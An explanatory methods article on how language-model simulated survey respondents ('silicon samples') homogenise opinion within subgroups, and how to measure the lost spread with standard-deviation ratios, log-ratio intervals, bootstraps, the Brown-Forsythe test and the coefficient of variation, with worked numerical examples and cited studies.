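# How language models flatten social subgroups, and how to measure the lost variety with standard deviation and coefficient of variation

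## Simulated survey respondents and the spread of answers within a group

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model produces in place of human respondents. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that continues a text word by word, following patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. The researcher gives the model a description of a person, called a persona, and tells it to answer a survey question as that person. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea and its name to Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could reproduce patterns of opinion from a large American election survey. Companies that sell the technique often use the terms "synthetic respondents" or "digital twins".

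A subgroup, which market researchers call a segment, is a set of people who share an attribute, such as a party or an age bracket. Its members rarely agree on everything, but their simulated counterparts tend to agree with one another more. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at a large American polling organisation, said in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that studies have found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate how much the public disagrees. To check this for a subgroup, a researcher needs a human benchmark, meaning its real members' answers to the same question. Homogenisation means that the simulated answers vary less within the subgroup than the benchmark answers do.

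Cost explains most of the interest in simulated samples. Roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and finish an interview, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, or tens of dollars per person, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine learning researcher published by AM 920 The Answer. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) paid about one US cent for each simulated respondent to a Singaporean survey, and half a cent when they put all the questions into one request.

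Polling and market research firms now promote or study simulated respondents. YouGov (2026) promotes digital twins to businesses, and Verasight reports that Gallup has begun to research simulated respondents. Synthetic polls are also used to predict elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that in 14 US Senate races they missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error), against 6.4 for same-day polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of human beings, so it has a stake in that result. The comparison also doesn't measure spread, because a margin is a kind of average. Social scientists use silicon samples to estimate opinion and to test questionnaires before fieldwork. Pew runs them only as experiments, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concluded from one such experiment that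 they estimate public opinion poorly. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, counted several startups and hundreds of papers, and expressed confusion about why anyone thinks this is a good idea.

### How to make a silicon sample

Most methods for simulating survey respondents start with a survey that real people have already answered. The researcher copies some attributes from one respondent's record into a persona and sends it to the model with a question. The model returns one answer, which is a single draw from the answers it could give, and the researcher records it as a number. The researcher then repeats the process with another question, another respondent, or the same persona for another draw. This method was already popular by the middle of 2025, as Morris noted in *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (2025).

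Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, printed a full example of their prompt. In paraphrase, and much shortened, it runs like this:

> Play a consumer with these attributes. You are a 47-year-old woman from a small Polish town. You had 14 years of schooling and have a paid job. Three people live in your household, you cope on your income, and your health is good. It is like you to care for nature and somewhat like you to follow traditions. How worried are you about climate change? Answer only with one of five options, from not at all worried to extremely worried.

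The real prompt lists 31 attributes, including 21 personal values, all taken from one actual respondent's answers to the European Social Survey. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 such personas, 500 for each of 28 countries, and put 15 questions to each, using a separate request for every question that carried over nothing from earlier requests. This produced 210,000 answers from each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. A simple program converted the wording of each answer into the survey's numerical code, but failed on 18 of Gemini's answers and one of GPT-5-mini's.

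Other teams give the model different information about each person. Lam and colleagues used 14 demographic attributes for each of 2,012 Singaporeans and generated 30 simulated respondents per person, or 60,360 in all, for each of two ways of asking. Ku and colleagues gave the model five demographic facts about a Taiwanese voter and that voter's answers to 28 questions, then asked it to fill in the answers to 14 others.

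The temperature setting controls how random the model's word choices are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so repeated answers to the same question are nearly identical. Raising the temperature makes less likely answers more common.

There is no agreed temperature for simulating survey respondents. Lam and colleagues set it to 1.0. Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini at 0 and GPT-5-mini at 1, which OpenAI does not let users change. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) used 0.3 and took a single draw per person and question, without measuring how much a second draw would have differed. A single draw takes little compute, but the researcher cannot separate the effect of the persona from chance.

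### Mean, variance and standard deviation

A survey statement might have five possible answers, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The variance is the average squared difference between each answer and the mean. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in points on the answer scale.

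Five people who answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale have a mean of 3. Their squared distances from the mean are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance is 2 and the SD is about 1.41. Five people who all answer 3 have the same mean but an SD of 0. The widest possible spread, with half the people at 1 and half at 5, gives an SD of 2. Since the SD can only range from 0 to 2, a drop of half a point is large.

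### Splitting the total variance

In a sample made up of several groups, people differ from others in their own group, and the groups also differ from one another. The law of total variance states that these two sources add up exactly to the whole:

total variance = Σ pₖσₖ² + Σ pₖ(μₖ − μ)²

Here pₖ is group k's share of the sample, μₖ is that group's mean, σₖ² is the variance among its members, and μ is the mean of the whole sample. The left-hand sum is the within-group variance, averaged over the groups. The right-hand sum is the between-group variance, which grows as the group means move apart.

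Suppose two human groups of equal size have means of 2 and 4, and the variance within each is 1. The overall mean is 3, and each group mean is one point away from it, so the between-group variance is 1. The total variance is 1 + 1 = 2.

Now suppose that a simulation of the same two groups gives means of 1.7 and 4.3, with a variance of only 0.31 inside each. The group means now lie 1.3 points from the centre, and 1.3 squared is 1.69. Total variance: 0.31 + 1.69 = 2, the same as before. An analyst who pools everybody finds an SD of 1.41 in the human data and 1.41 in the simulated data, and may well conclude that the model has captured the variety of opinion. Inside each group, though, the SD has fallen from 1 to 0.56, since 0.56 is the square root of 0.31. (Researchers often write such a fall as an SD ratio, simulated over human, which here is also 0.56.)

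The following shares of answers would produce exactly these figures:

| Answer | Group A, human | Group A, simulated | Group B, human | Group B, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 35% |
| Mean | 2 | 1.7 | 4 | 4.3 |
| SD | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |

In group A, 20% of the humans are neutral and 10% agree with the statement, while 5% of the simulated respondents are neutral and none agree. The human groups overlap on answers 2, 3 and 4, but the simulated groups overlap only on 3. A chart of the pooled answers would partly reveal the problem, because the humans are spread evenly over all five options while few simulated respondents choose the middle one. The pooled SD does not show this difference, so the humans and the simulation have to be compared within each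 subgroup.

The European data showed a very similar pattern. Instead of comparing two groups, Suchecki and Florès used a regression (a formula fitted to predict answers from attributes) to split the variance into a part that the 31 persona attributes predict and a remainder that they do not. The remainder serves as the within-group variance, where a "group" is everyone with a similar profile. Suchecki and Florès set the human variance on each question to 1 and averaged over the 15 questions. For the real respondents, the attributes accounted for 0.192 and the remainder was 0.808. For Gemini, the attributes accounted for 0.617 and the remainder was 0.255.

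Gemini's total is thus 0.872, only 13 percent below the human figure, so it would pass a quick check of overall spread. Yet more than two-thirds of the variation among people with similar profiles is missing. The SD of what remains is about 0.56 of the human level, much as in the invented example. On the question of whether most people can be trusted, the attributes alone produced more variance in Gemini's answers (1.213) than the total variance in the human answers, so a pooled comparison would suggest that Gemini's answers vary too much. The human remainder of 0.808 includes passing moods and mistakes in answering as well as lasting differences between people, so a perfect simulation of opinions would not necessarily need to reproduce all of it.

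### Uniform members, similar groups and repeated draws

Words like "flattening" are ambiguous because a silicon sample can be too uniform in more than one way. Homogenisation means that members of the same subgroup answer too much alike, whether or not the subgroups resemble each other. A model could give Democrats and Republicans nearly the same average while letting the members of each party disagree as much as real ones do. It could also widen the gap between the parties and make each of them unanimous, as in the example above.

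Studies of group averages measure only the distance between groups, and their results vary. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that they compress the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerate them on others. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and make some answers look nearly universal. Exaggerated differences between groups often occur alongside homogenisation within them, so they are not evidence against it. When both occur, the wider gap between groups can hide the lost variety within each one.

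Run-to-run variation is the difference between repeated draws for the same persona. It measures the model's consistency rather than the variety of the simulated population. At temperature 0, a model may give the same answer every time for one persona and still give very different answers for different personas. Suchecki and Florès measured run-to-run variation in GPT-5-mini by asking each of 1,000 personas all 15 questions three times. Any two draws for the same persona and question matched exactly 70.5 percent of the time. The run-to-run variance was 0.098 on the scale where human variance is 1. That is about 12 percent of the 0.808 variance among real people with similar profiles, so repeated draws add far too little variation to replace what is missing.

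Run-to-run variation contributes to the SD of a simulated subgroup. By the law of total variance, applied again within the subgroup, the subgroup's variance is the variance among its personas' average answers plus the average run-to-run variance. The size of each part depends on how the researcher wrote the personas. If a persona contains only the group label ("you are a Republican"), every simulated member is the same persona, so all of the spread is chance, and at temperature 0 there would be almost none. If the personas carry thirty attributes from real people, members' answers can also differ because of those attributes.

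The reported spread also depends on whether the researcher averages repeated draws. Averaging 30 draws for each persona before computing the SD removes nearly all of the run-to-run variation, so it gives a narrower spread than keeping every draw from the same simulation.

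## Comparing a subgroup's standard deviation with the human one

The SD ratio is the simulated subgroup's standard deviation divided by the human subgroup's. It measures how much spread the simulation has lost, so a ratio of 0.65 means 35 percent less spread. Most of the work is in making sure that the two lists of answers differ only in who gave them, and in estimating how far the ratio could be off by chance.

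A careful comparison runs as follows:

1. Build one persona for each human respondent, from that person's own record. If the real Republicans are between 20 and 85 years old and the simulated ones are all 45, the simulated SD may be too small for a reason that has nothing to do with the model.
2. Ask the question in the same words, with the same answer options. An SD of 1 on a five-point scale and an SD of 1 on a 0-to-100 slider are very different amounts of disagreement.
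3. Take one draw per persona, in a separate request, because each human answered once and without seeing anyone else's answers.
4. Leave out a persona's answer wherever its human counterpart skipped the question. If the survey uses weights, apply the same ones to both lists.
5. Compute the two SDs for each subgroup and each question. With samples, divide the sum of squared distances by n − 1 rather than n, as most statistical software does.
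6. Divide the simulated SD by the human SD and attach an interval to the result.
7. Summarise the ratios over questions.

Exact matching is possible when the researcher has the full record of every human respondent. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) had such records for its 19 studies and paired every simulated answer with the answer of the human counterpart. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (Tsai and Lai, 2026) had to match more loosely. It used simulated consumers to repeat six published marketing experiments in which people had judged images such as logos. Each simulated panel was as large as the original human sample, and each persona got a separate conversation with the model. But for the samples of American adults, the study drew ages evenly from 18 to 65, which may not match the ages of the people who took part.

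### Separating the average from the spread

A simulated subgroup can have the wrong average, the wrong spread, or both. Glass's delta measures the error in the average:

Δ = (simulated mean − human mean) / human SD

Suppose the real members of a subgroup have a mean of 3.4 and an SD of 1.20, and the simulated members have a mean of 4.0 and an SD of 0.78. Delta is 0.6 / 1.20 = 0.5, so the simulated average is half a human SD too high. The SD ratio is 0.78 / 1.20 = 0.65.

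The two errors are easy to mix up. An analyst who measured the simulated answers' distances from the human mean, instead of from their own mean, would get a "spread" of 0.98 and report a ratio of 0.82. The error in the average would hide about half of the lost variety. Many measures of the distance between two whole distributions have the same weakness, because they rise with either error and don't show which occurred.

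The human SD belongs in the denominator because it is the fixed reference for the comparison. If the denominator included the simulated SD, delta would grow whenever the simulated answers became more uniform, even if neither mean changed.

In Tsai and Lai's results, the error in the averages and the error in the spread did not always change together. They tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, with and without the original study's statistical results in the prompt. Adding those results brought both models' averages closer to the human ones, although none of the improvements was statistically significant on its own. With plain-text prompts, the SD ratio rose from 0.335 to 0.400 for GPT-5.4-mini but fell from 0.430 to 0.283 for GPT-4o-mini. A researcher who checked only the averages would have judged the new prompt better for GPT-4o-mini and missed that its answers had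 become more alike.

These measures require the human SD, which published studies sometimes leave out. Tsai and Lai could compute both measures for only three of their six experiments.

### An interval for the ratio

Another 50 people from the same subgroup would have a slightly different SD, so the ratio needs an interval. Ratios are awkward to work with directly, because half and double are equally large changes but 0.5 is closer to 1 than 2 is. Natural logarithms fix this: ln 0.5 is −0.69 and ln 2 is +0.69. Researchers in ecology and medicine already use the log of an SD ratio to ask whether a treatment makes individuals more or less alike, and *One dataset, four meta-analyses* describes the method for ecologists. For two independent groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, its approximate standard error is:

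SE = √( 1/(2(n₁ − 1)) + 1/(2(n₂ − 1)) )

Take the subgroup above, with 50 real members and 500 simulated ones:

- The log of the ratio is ln 0.65 = −0.431.
- The standard error is √(1/98 + 1/998) = 0.106.
- The 95 percent interval for the log is −0.431 ± 1.96 × 0.106, or −0.638 to −0.223.
- Turning the logs back into ratios gives an interval of about 0.53 to 0.80.

The simulated subgroup therefore has between 20 and 47 percent less spread than the real one. The ratio is clearly below 1, but the data are too imprecise to show whether the loss is moderate or severe.

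Generating more simulated respondents hardly helps. Under the square root, the 50 humans contribute 0.0102 and the 500 simulated respondents contribute only 0.0010. Even an infinite simulated sample would remove only the smaller part. The table keeps the two SDs fixed and changes the sample sizes:

| Real members | Simulated members | Standard error of the log ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
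|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.143 | 0.49 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.106 | 0.53 to 0.80 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 0.101 | 0.53 to 0.79 |
| 200 | 500 | 0.059 | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.60 to 0.71 |

Using a hundred times as many simulated respondents narrows the interval by about a hundredth of a point, while adding 150 real people nearly halves it. This is a problem in practice because people turn to simulation most readily for small groups that are expensive to survey, and the human SD is least certain for those groups. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) argues that too many synthetic answers create false precision in simulated surveys in general, and proposes a method for choosing how many to generate. For questions with two answers, that number also estimates how many real people the model is worth.

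Small samples also bias the log ratio slightly. The usual correction, which *Magnitude and heterogeneity of brain structural abnormalities in 22q11.2 deletion syndrome* applies to brain scans, adds 1/(2(n − 1)) for the group in the numerator and subtracts the same term for the group in the denominator. In the example, this lowers the ratio only from 0.65 to 0.644. With ten real members, it would lower the ratio by about 5 percent, enough to make the correction worthwhile.

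A bigger worry is that the standard error formula assumes answers follow a bell curve, which survey answers on a five-point scale rarely do. If the human answers fall evenly on all five options, the formula overstates the uncertainty in their SD by about 70 percent. But if 95 percent of simulated respondents choose 4 and the rest choose 3, the SD depends entirely on how many 3s are in the sample, and the formula understates the uncertainty by a factor of nearly three. The formula is therefore good for planning and for a first look, but a final result needs a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

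### The Brown-Forsythe test and the bootstrap

The Brown-Forsythe test checks whether two groups have different spreads, without assuming that the answers follow a bell curve. Morton Brown and Alan Forsythe published it in 1974. The analyst replaces each answer with its distance from its group's median, then tests whether the average distance differs between the groups.

Suppose five humans answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and five simulated respondents answer 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Both medians are 3. The humans' distances from the median are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2. The simulated respondents' distances are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.4. The humans are on average three times as far from the median, but with so few respondents the test gives a p-value of about 0.11, so a gap this large could easily be chance.

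That example also shows the test's main limitation, which is that a high p-value may mean either that the spreads are equal or that the human subgroup is too small to reveal a difference. With thousands of answers, the test will detect even a difference too small to matter. It doesn't estimate the size of the loss, so it cannot replace the ratio and its interval.

The bootstrap gives an interval for the SD ratio without assuming that the answers follow a particular distribution. The analyst draws personas at random from the simulated sample, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original. The analyst does the same with the humans, computes the SD ratio, and repeats all these steps a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the ratios form the interval. If each persona has a human counterpart, the analyst should resample the two as a pair, since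 their answers may be related.

When the sample contains several draws for each persona, they must stay together too. Drawing a persona then brings in all of its answers.

### Summarising over many questions

A survey with 20 questions and five subgroups gives 100 SD ratios to test. Even if the simulation had exactly the right spread everywhere, about five of the 100 tests would be significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level, so a summary across questions is more informative than a list of the significant ratios.

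*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) provides a good template for this step, although it measures differences between groups rather than disagreement within them. The researchers asked language models to estimate how acceptable people in each of 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios. For each scenario, they divided the SD of the model's 90 estimates by the SD of the 90 survey averages. They then averaged the 150 ratios and computed a bootstrap interval from 2,000 resamples of the scenarios. For GPT-5, the average ratio was 0.49, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.57.

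The scenarios combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with ten situations. The ten scenarios about kissing are not independent evidence, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated the calculation by resampling whole behaviours. The interval stayed below 1. Survey questions often come in batches of similar items, and a summary over them needs to resample whole batches in the same way.

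A plain average of ratios can hide lost spread when one ratio is large. Suppose four questions have ratios of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 3.0. Their average is 1.05, although three of the four have lost 60 percent of their spread. In one configuration that Tsai and Lai tested, a single outlier among eight values brought the average ratio close to 1. Averaging the logs and converting back gives 0.66 in the invented example, and the median gives 0.4. The median also works when a simulated SD is zero, where the log average fails because zero has no logarithm. A simulated SD was zero when every consumer simulated by GPT-5.4-mini gave a 7 for the durability of a sofa sold under a circular logo.

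### Averaged draws and repeated draws

Averaging repeated draws invalidates a comparison with human answers, because each human gave only one answer. Averaging is sensible if the goal is a stable estimate of each persona's answer.

If B is the variance among the personas' long-run average answers and R is the run-to-run variance, averaging k draws per persona lowers the subgroup's variance from B + R to B + R/k. For example, if the total variance is 1.0 and half of it is run-to-run variance, a single draw per persona gives an SD of 1.0. Averaging three draws gives √(0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.82, and averaging 30 gives √(0.5 + 0.5/30) = 0.72. If the human SD is also 1.0, the model has reproduced the human spread, and the apparent 28 percent loss at 30 draws comes entirely from the averaging.

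How much averaging lowers the SD depends on how much the model's answers vary from run to run. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model produced three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and the researchers used the average of the three. About 96 percent of the variance lay between survey responses and 4 percent between repeated forecasts, so averaging lowered the SD by little more than 1 percent. A researcher can estimate the run-to-run variation by asking a few hundred personas the same question twice.

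Keeping every draw avoids this problem, but draws from the same persona are not independent. Suppose a researcher takes 30 draws for each of 100 personas. The SD of the 3,000 answers is a fair estimate of the spread, but if half of the variance is run-to-run, the answers contain about as much information about the SD as 360 independent answers would. Using 3,000 as the sample size makes the simulated sample's part of the standard error nearly three times too small. A bootstrap that resamples whole personas corrects for this.

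The error does little harm when the human subgroup is small, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the human sample. It matters more in comparisons between two models or two prompts, where both samples are simulated and both can seem far larger than they are.

### Error in the human benchmark

The human SD includes chance as well as lasting differences of opinion. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, whom Suchecki and Florès cite, argue that people answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment, so the same person may answer differently next week without changing their opinions.

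Reliability is the share of the variance in the answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If the reliability is 0.7, those differences alone would give an SD of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 times the observed one. A simulation that reproduced all of them and none of the noise would therefore have an SD ratio of 0.84. That is enough for studying what people think, but a simulation meant to predict survey results should also reproduce the noise and aim for a ratio of 1.

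In the running example, correcting for a reliability of 0.7 lowers the human SD from 1.20 to 1.00. The ratio rises from 0.65 to 0.78, with an interval of 0.63 to 0.96 if the reliability is known exactly. Error in the human answers could therefore explain about a third of the apparent loss.

This correction is fair only if the simulated answers get the same treatment, since they contain chance variation of their own. If half of the simulated variance is run-to-run, the lasting differences between personas have an SD of only 0.55. Dividing this by the corrected human SD of 1.00 gives a ratio of 0.55, which is lower than the uncorrected 0.65. An analyst who removes noise from the human side alone will make the model look better than it is. (The two consistent choices are single answers against single answers, or lasting differences against lasting differences.)

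To estimate reliability, a researcher must ask the same people the same questions again. Twin-2K-500, the data set behind the 19 studies of digital twins, includes these repeated answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) used 76,146 pairs of them from 2,058 people to split the variance of human answers into its parts. Most surveys ask each question only once, so the analyst has to borrow a reliability estimate from similar questions or show the result for several plausible reliabilities.

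Many online surveys recruit anyone who signs up in return for a small reward, and some of these people click through without trying to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured the problem for Pew Research Center with a survey of 11,114 American adults. The survey included questions to which the honest answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent said they used a social media platform that does not exist. In all, 18 percent gave at least one impossible answer.

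Respondents who answer at random can widen the human spread. Suppose that 82 percent of a subgroup answer honestly, with a mean of 3.8 and an SD of 0.90, and that the other 18 percent choose among the five options at random. The SD of the whole subgroup is then 1.06. A simulation that reproduced the honest answers perfectly would have a simulated-to-human SD ratio of 0.85, and the analyst would wrongly report a loss of variety.

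Bogus answers can also bias the comparison in the other direction, because they aren't always random. Mercer found that some respondents say yes to almost anything and that inattentive ones favour whichever option comes first. When "should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" was the first of two options about undocumented immigrants, 43 percent chose it, compared with 34 percent when it came second. If bogus respondents mostly choose an answer that honest members already favour, the human SD shrinks and the simulation appears to preserve more of the subgroup's variety than it does. Mercer did not measure SDs, so the size of either effect on an SD ratio is unknown.

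The problem is also worse in some subgroups than in others. Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, many of them probably falsely. The effect of answer order on the immigration question was 9 percentage points among all adults, 15 among those who said they were under 30, and 17 among those who said they were Hispanic. An analyst who uses such a survey as a benchmark might conclude that a model flattens young or Hispanic people more than others, when the difference comes from the human data.

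Screening helps only partly. Removing everyone who gave an impossible answer cut the order effect on the immigration question from 9 points to 4 among all adults, and from 17 to 9 among Hispanic respondents. Keeping only the people whose names and addresses matched a national voter file raised the order effect to 14 points, because many honest people had declined to give their details. Mercer reports that surveys which recruit offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents. They are therefore a better benchmark for spread, even if they contain fewer members of each subgroup.

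### Kim and Lee's protocol

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, compared both kinds of variance for the same model and survey. Their data were the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972. They reduced the answers to every question to 1 for positive or 0 for negative.

Kim and Lee use a small language model, Alpaca-7B, only to convert the text of each question into a list of numbers, rather than prompting it with a persona. A second network combines these numbers with numerical profiles of the respondent and the survey year, both of which it learns from the survey data. It then outputs the probability that the respondent would give the positive answer. They trained the system on 90 percent of the data, tested it on the other 10 percent, and repeated this with a different 10 percent each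 time until they had tested it on all the data. The system predicts individuals well. When it fills in scattered missing answers, it ranks a random positive answer above a random negative one about 87 percent of the time.

They sorted respondents in five ways: by gender, race, age, education and political stance. The last of these has seven subgroups, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. For each question they then computed two quantities, once from the predictions and once from the real answers:

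- For between-group variance, they averaged the answers in each subgroup and took the SD of those averages. If 30, 50 and 70 percent of three subgroups agree with a statement, the averages are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and their SD is 0.20.
- For within-group variance, they took the SD of the individual answers inside each subgroup. Because the real answers were all 0 or 1, they first turned each predicted probability into a 0 or a 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line.

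The model captured between-group variance well, particularly for political stance and education. Within groups, the predicted SD tended to be larger for subgroups and questions with a larger human SD, and Kim and Lee describe this correlation as strong. But the predicted SDs were too low in most demographic categories. Kim and Lee consider this underestimation a limitation of their model and connect it to the overly uniform answers that other researchers have found with language models.

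The two within-group findings are compatible because a correlation does not depend on the overall size of the SDs. If every predicted SD were half the corresponding human SD, the correlation would be perfect, yet every subgroup would have lost half its spread. A study that reports only the correlation between simulated and human SDs has therefore not tested for homogenisation.

The shortfall is notable because this model, unlike a prompted persona, had learned from each person's own answers to other questions. But some of the shortfall may come from the dividing line at 0.5. On a question with two answers, the SD depends only on the share who agree, so an error in that share can change it. Suppose every member of a subgroup has a 60 percent chance of agreeing, and the model predicts exactly that. About 60 percent of the real members will agree, which gives an SD of 0.49, but the dividing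 line turns every prediction into a 1, so the predicted SD is 0. Drawing each answer at random from its predicted probability would restore the SD of 0.49 and separate the loss caused by the dividing line from the loss caused by the model.

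## When the coefficient of variation helps and when it misleads

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation (SD) divided by the mean. If a group spends an average of 40 dollars a month per person, with an SD of 10 dollars, the CV is 0.25. The CV ratio is the simulated subgroup's CV divided by the human subgroup's CV.

The CV divides the SD by the mean because large things tend to vary more than small ones. Adult elephants differ in weight by hundreds of kilograms and adult mice by a few grams, but that doesn't make elephants the more varied species. Nakagawa, Poulin and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of variation*, proposed the CV ratio to ecologists for this reason. A treatment that raises an average often raises the SD with it, and dividing by the mean removes the change in spread expected from the change in the average alone. The CV also has no units, so it is the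 same in dollars as in cents.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked language models for the same figure in three wordings and computed the CV of the three answers. A CV of 0.05 means the answers are close together, while answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 have a CV of about 0.4.

### Quantities with a true zero

A scale has a true zero if zero means none of the quantity being measured, as it does for money spent, hours worked or visits to a shop. On such a scale, 80 is twice as much as 40. *Performance of Some Estimators of Relative Variability* (Ospina and Marmolejo-Ramos, 2019) restricts the CV to data of this kind, called ratio-scale data.

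Suppose that a model overestimates how much the members of a subgroup spend each month:

| | Human | Simulated | Simulated / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $40 | $80 | 2.00 |
| SD | $30 | $45 | 1.50 |
| CV | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The simulated consumers vary more than the real ones when measured by SD, but less when measured by CV. Both results are correct, because the SD measures the spread in dollars and the CV measures that spread relative to average spending. A company needs the SD if it wants to know how many customers spend more than $150, and the CV if it wants to know whether its best customers spend two or three times the average.

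The last column also shows that the CV ratio is the SD ratio divided by the ratio of the means (1.50 / 2.00 = 0.75). A low CV ratio can therefore come from a narrower spread, a higher average, or both. It can also be read as the SD ratio after the simulated amounts are rescaled to match the human mean. For example, a researcher who knows the true average from sales records might halve every simulated amount, which gives a mean of $40 and an SD of $22.50, or 75 percent of the human SD.

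Rescaling makes sense if the model's error is roughly multiplicative. If the model had instead added $40 to everyone's spending, the mean would be $80, the SD would still be $30, and the CV would fall to 0.375. The CV ratio would be 0.5, even though the dollar gap between any two consumers would be unchanged. The analyst can tell the two errors apart by looking at low spenders, since someone who spends $2 would be shown spending $4 if the model doubled the amount and $42 if it added $40.

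### The log CV ratio

Nakagawa and colleagues work with the logarithm of the CV ratio, for the same reasons that apply to the SD ratio. With h for the human subgroup and s for the simulated one, their measure is:

lnCVR = ln(CVₛ / CVₕ) + 1/(2(nₛ − 1)) − 1/(2(nₕ − 1))

The last two terms are the same bias correction as for the SD ratio. The approximate standard error is:

SE = √( CVₕ²/nₕ + 1/(2(nₕ − 1)) + CVₛ²/nₛ + 1/(2(nₛ − 1)) )

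This version omits a term for the correlation between means and SDs, which the full formula subtracts for each group. It includes the two CV² terms because the analyst has to estimate the means as well as the SDs.

With 50 real consumers and 500 simulated ones, the standard error of the log CV ratio is √(0.0113 + 0.0102 + 0.0006 + 0.0010) = 0.152. Without the bias correction, which hardly matters here, the 95 percent interval for the CV ratio of 0.75 runs from 0.56 to 1.01. The interval for the SD ratio of 1.50 runs from 1.22 to 1.85. So the simulated consumers clearly have more spread in dollars, but the data do not quite rule out equal relative spread. Spending usually consists of many small amounts and a few large ones, so a bootstrap is safer than either formula.

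Nakagawa and colleagues point out that their measure also assumes that the SD grows in proportion to the mean. Many quantities don't behave that way. If people visit a shop at random moments, the variance of the number of visits equals its mean. An average of 4 visits then has an SD of 2 and a CV of 0.5, while an average of 16 has an SD of 4 and a CV of 0.25. If a model quadrupled the average but kept the visits random, the CV ratio would be 0.5, and the analyst would mistake the higher mean for a loss of variety.

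Nakagawa and colleagues advise checking first whether the SD rises in a straight line with the mean. When it doesn't, they recommend a regression that predicts the log of the SD from the log of the mean and a marker for the group. In a survey comparison, each combination of subgroup and question would supply two rows, one human and one simulated, and the marker would identify which is which. The coefficient on the marker then estimates how much lower the simulated SD is at the same mean. The regression also works on scales without a true zero if the analyst replaces the log of the mean with the mean itself, and perhaps its square.

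### Why the CV fails on rating scales

Most survey questions ask for a rating, and a rating scale has no true zero. The number 1 for "strongly disagree" is a label, and an answer of 4 does not mean twice as much agreement as an answer of 2. A survey company could just as well number the options from 0 to 4 or from 5 down to 1.

The CV depends on that arbitrary choice. Take a five-point question on which the human subgroup has a mean of 3 and the simulated one a mean of 4. Both have an SD of 1.2, so the members of each disagree by the same amount:

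| Numbering of the options | Human mean | Simulated mean | Human CV | Simulated CV | CV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 1 (reversed) | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| −2 to 2 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 1.20 | undefined |

With the usual numbering, the simulation appears to have lost 25% of its variety as measured by the coefficient of variation. When the scale is reversed, the same answers appear to have gained 50%. The SD ratio is 1 in every row.

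The CV can be misleading after adding or subtracting a constant, but multiplying by a constant does no harm. A script in *Histogram lies about distribution shape* (2021), a critique of the CV, uses the numbers 12, 6 and 3, which have a CV of 0.65. Tripling them leaves the CV unchanged, but subtracting 2 from each raises it to 0.92.

When a model rates things more favourably than people do, its higher mean lowers the CV, which then exaggerates homogenisation. *What is synthetic sample* (Ostler and Kalidas, 2023) reports an early test in which the market research company Kantar gave GPT-4 the demographic profiles of about 5,000 survey respondents and asked it to rate a luxury product and technology from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings were more positive than the respondents', especially on questions about the emotions connected with using the product and less so on price. On a negatively worded item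 such as "I was disappointed with this product", a favourable model's mean would be too low, and the CV would hide a loss of spread instead of exaggerating it.

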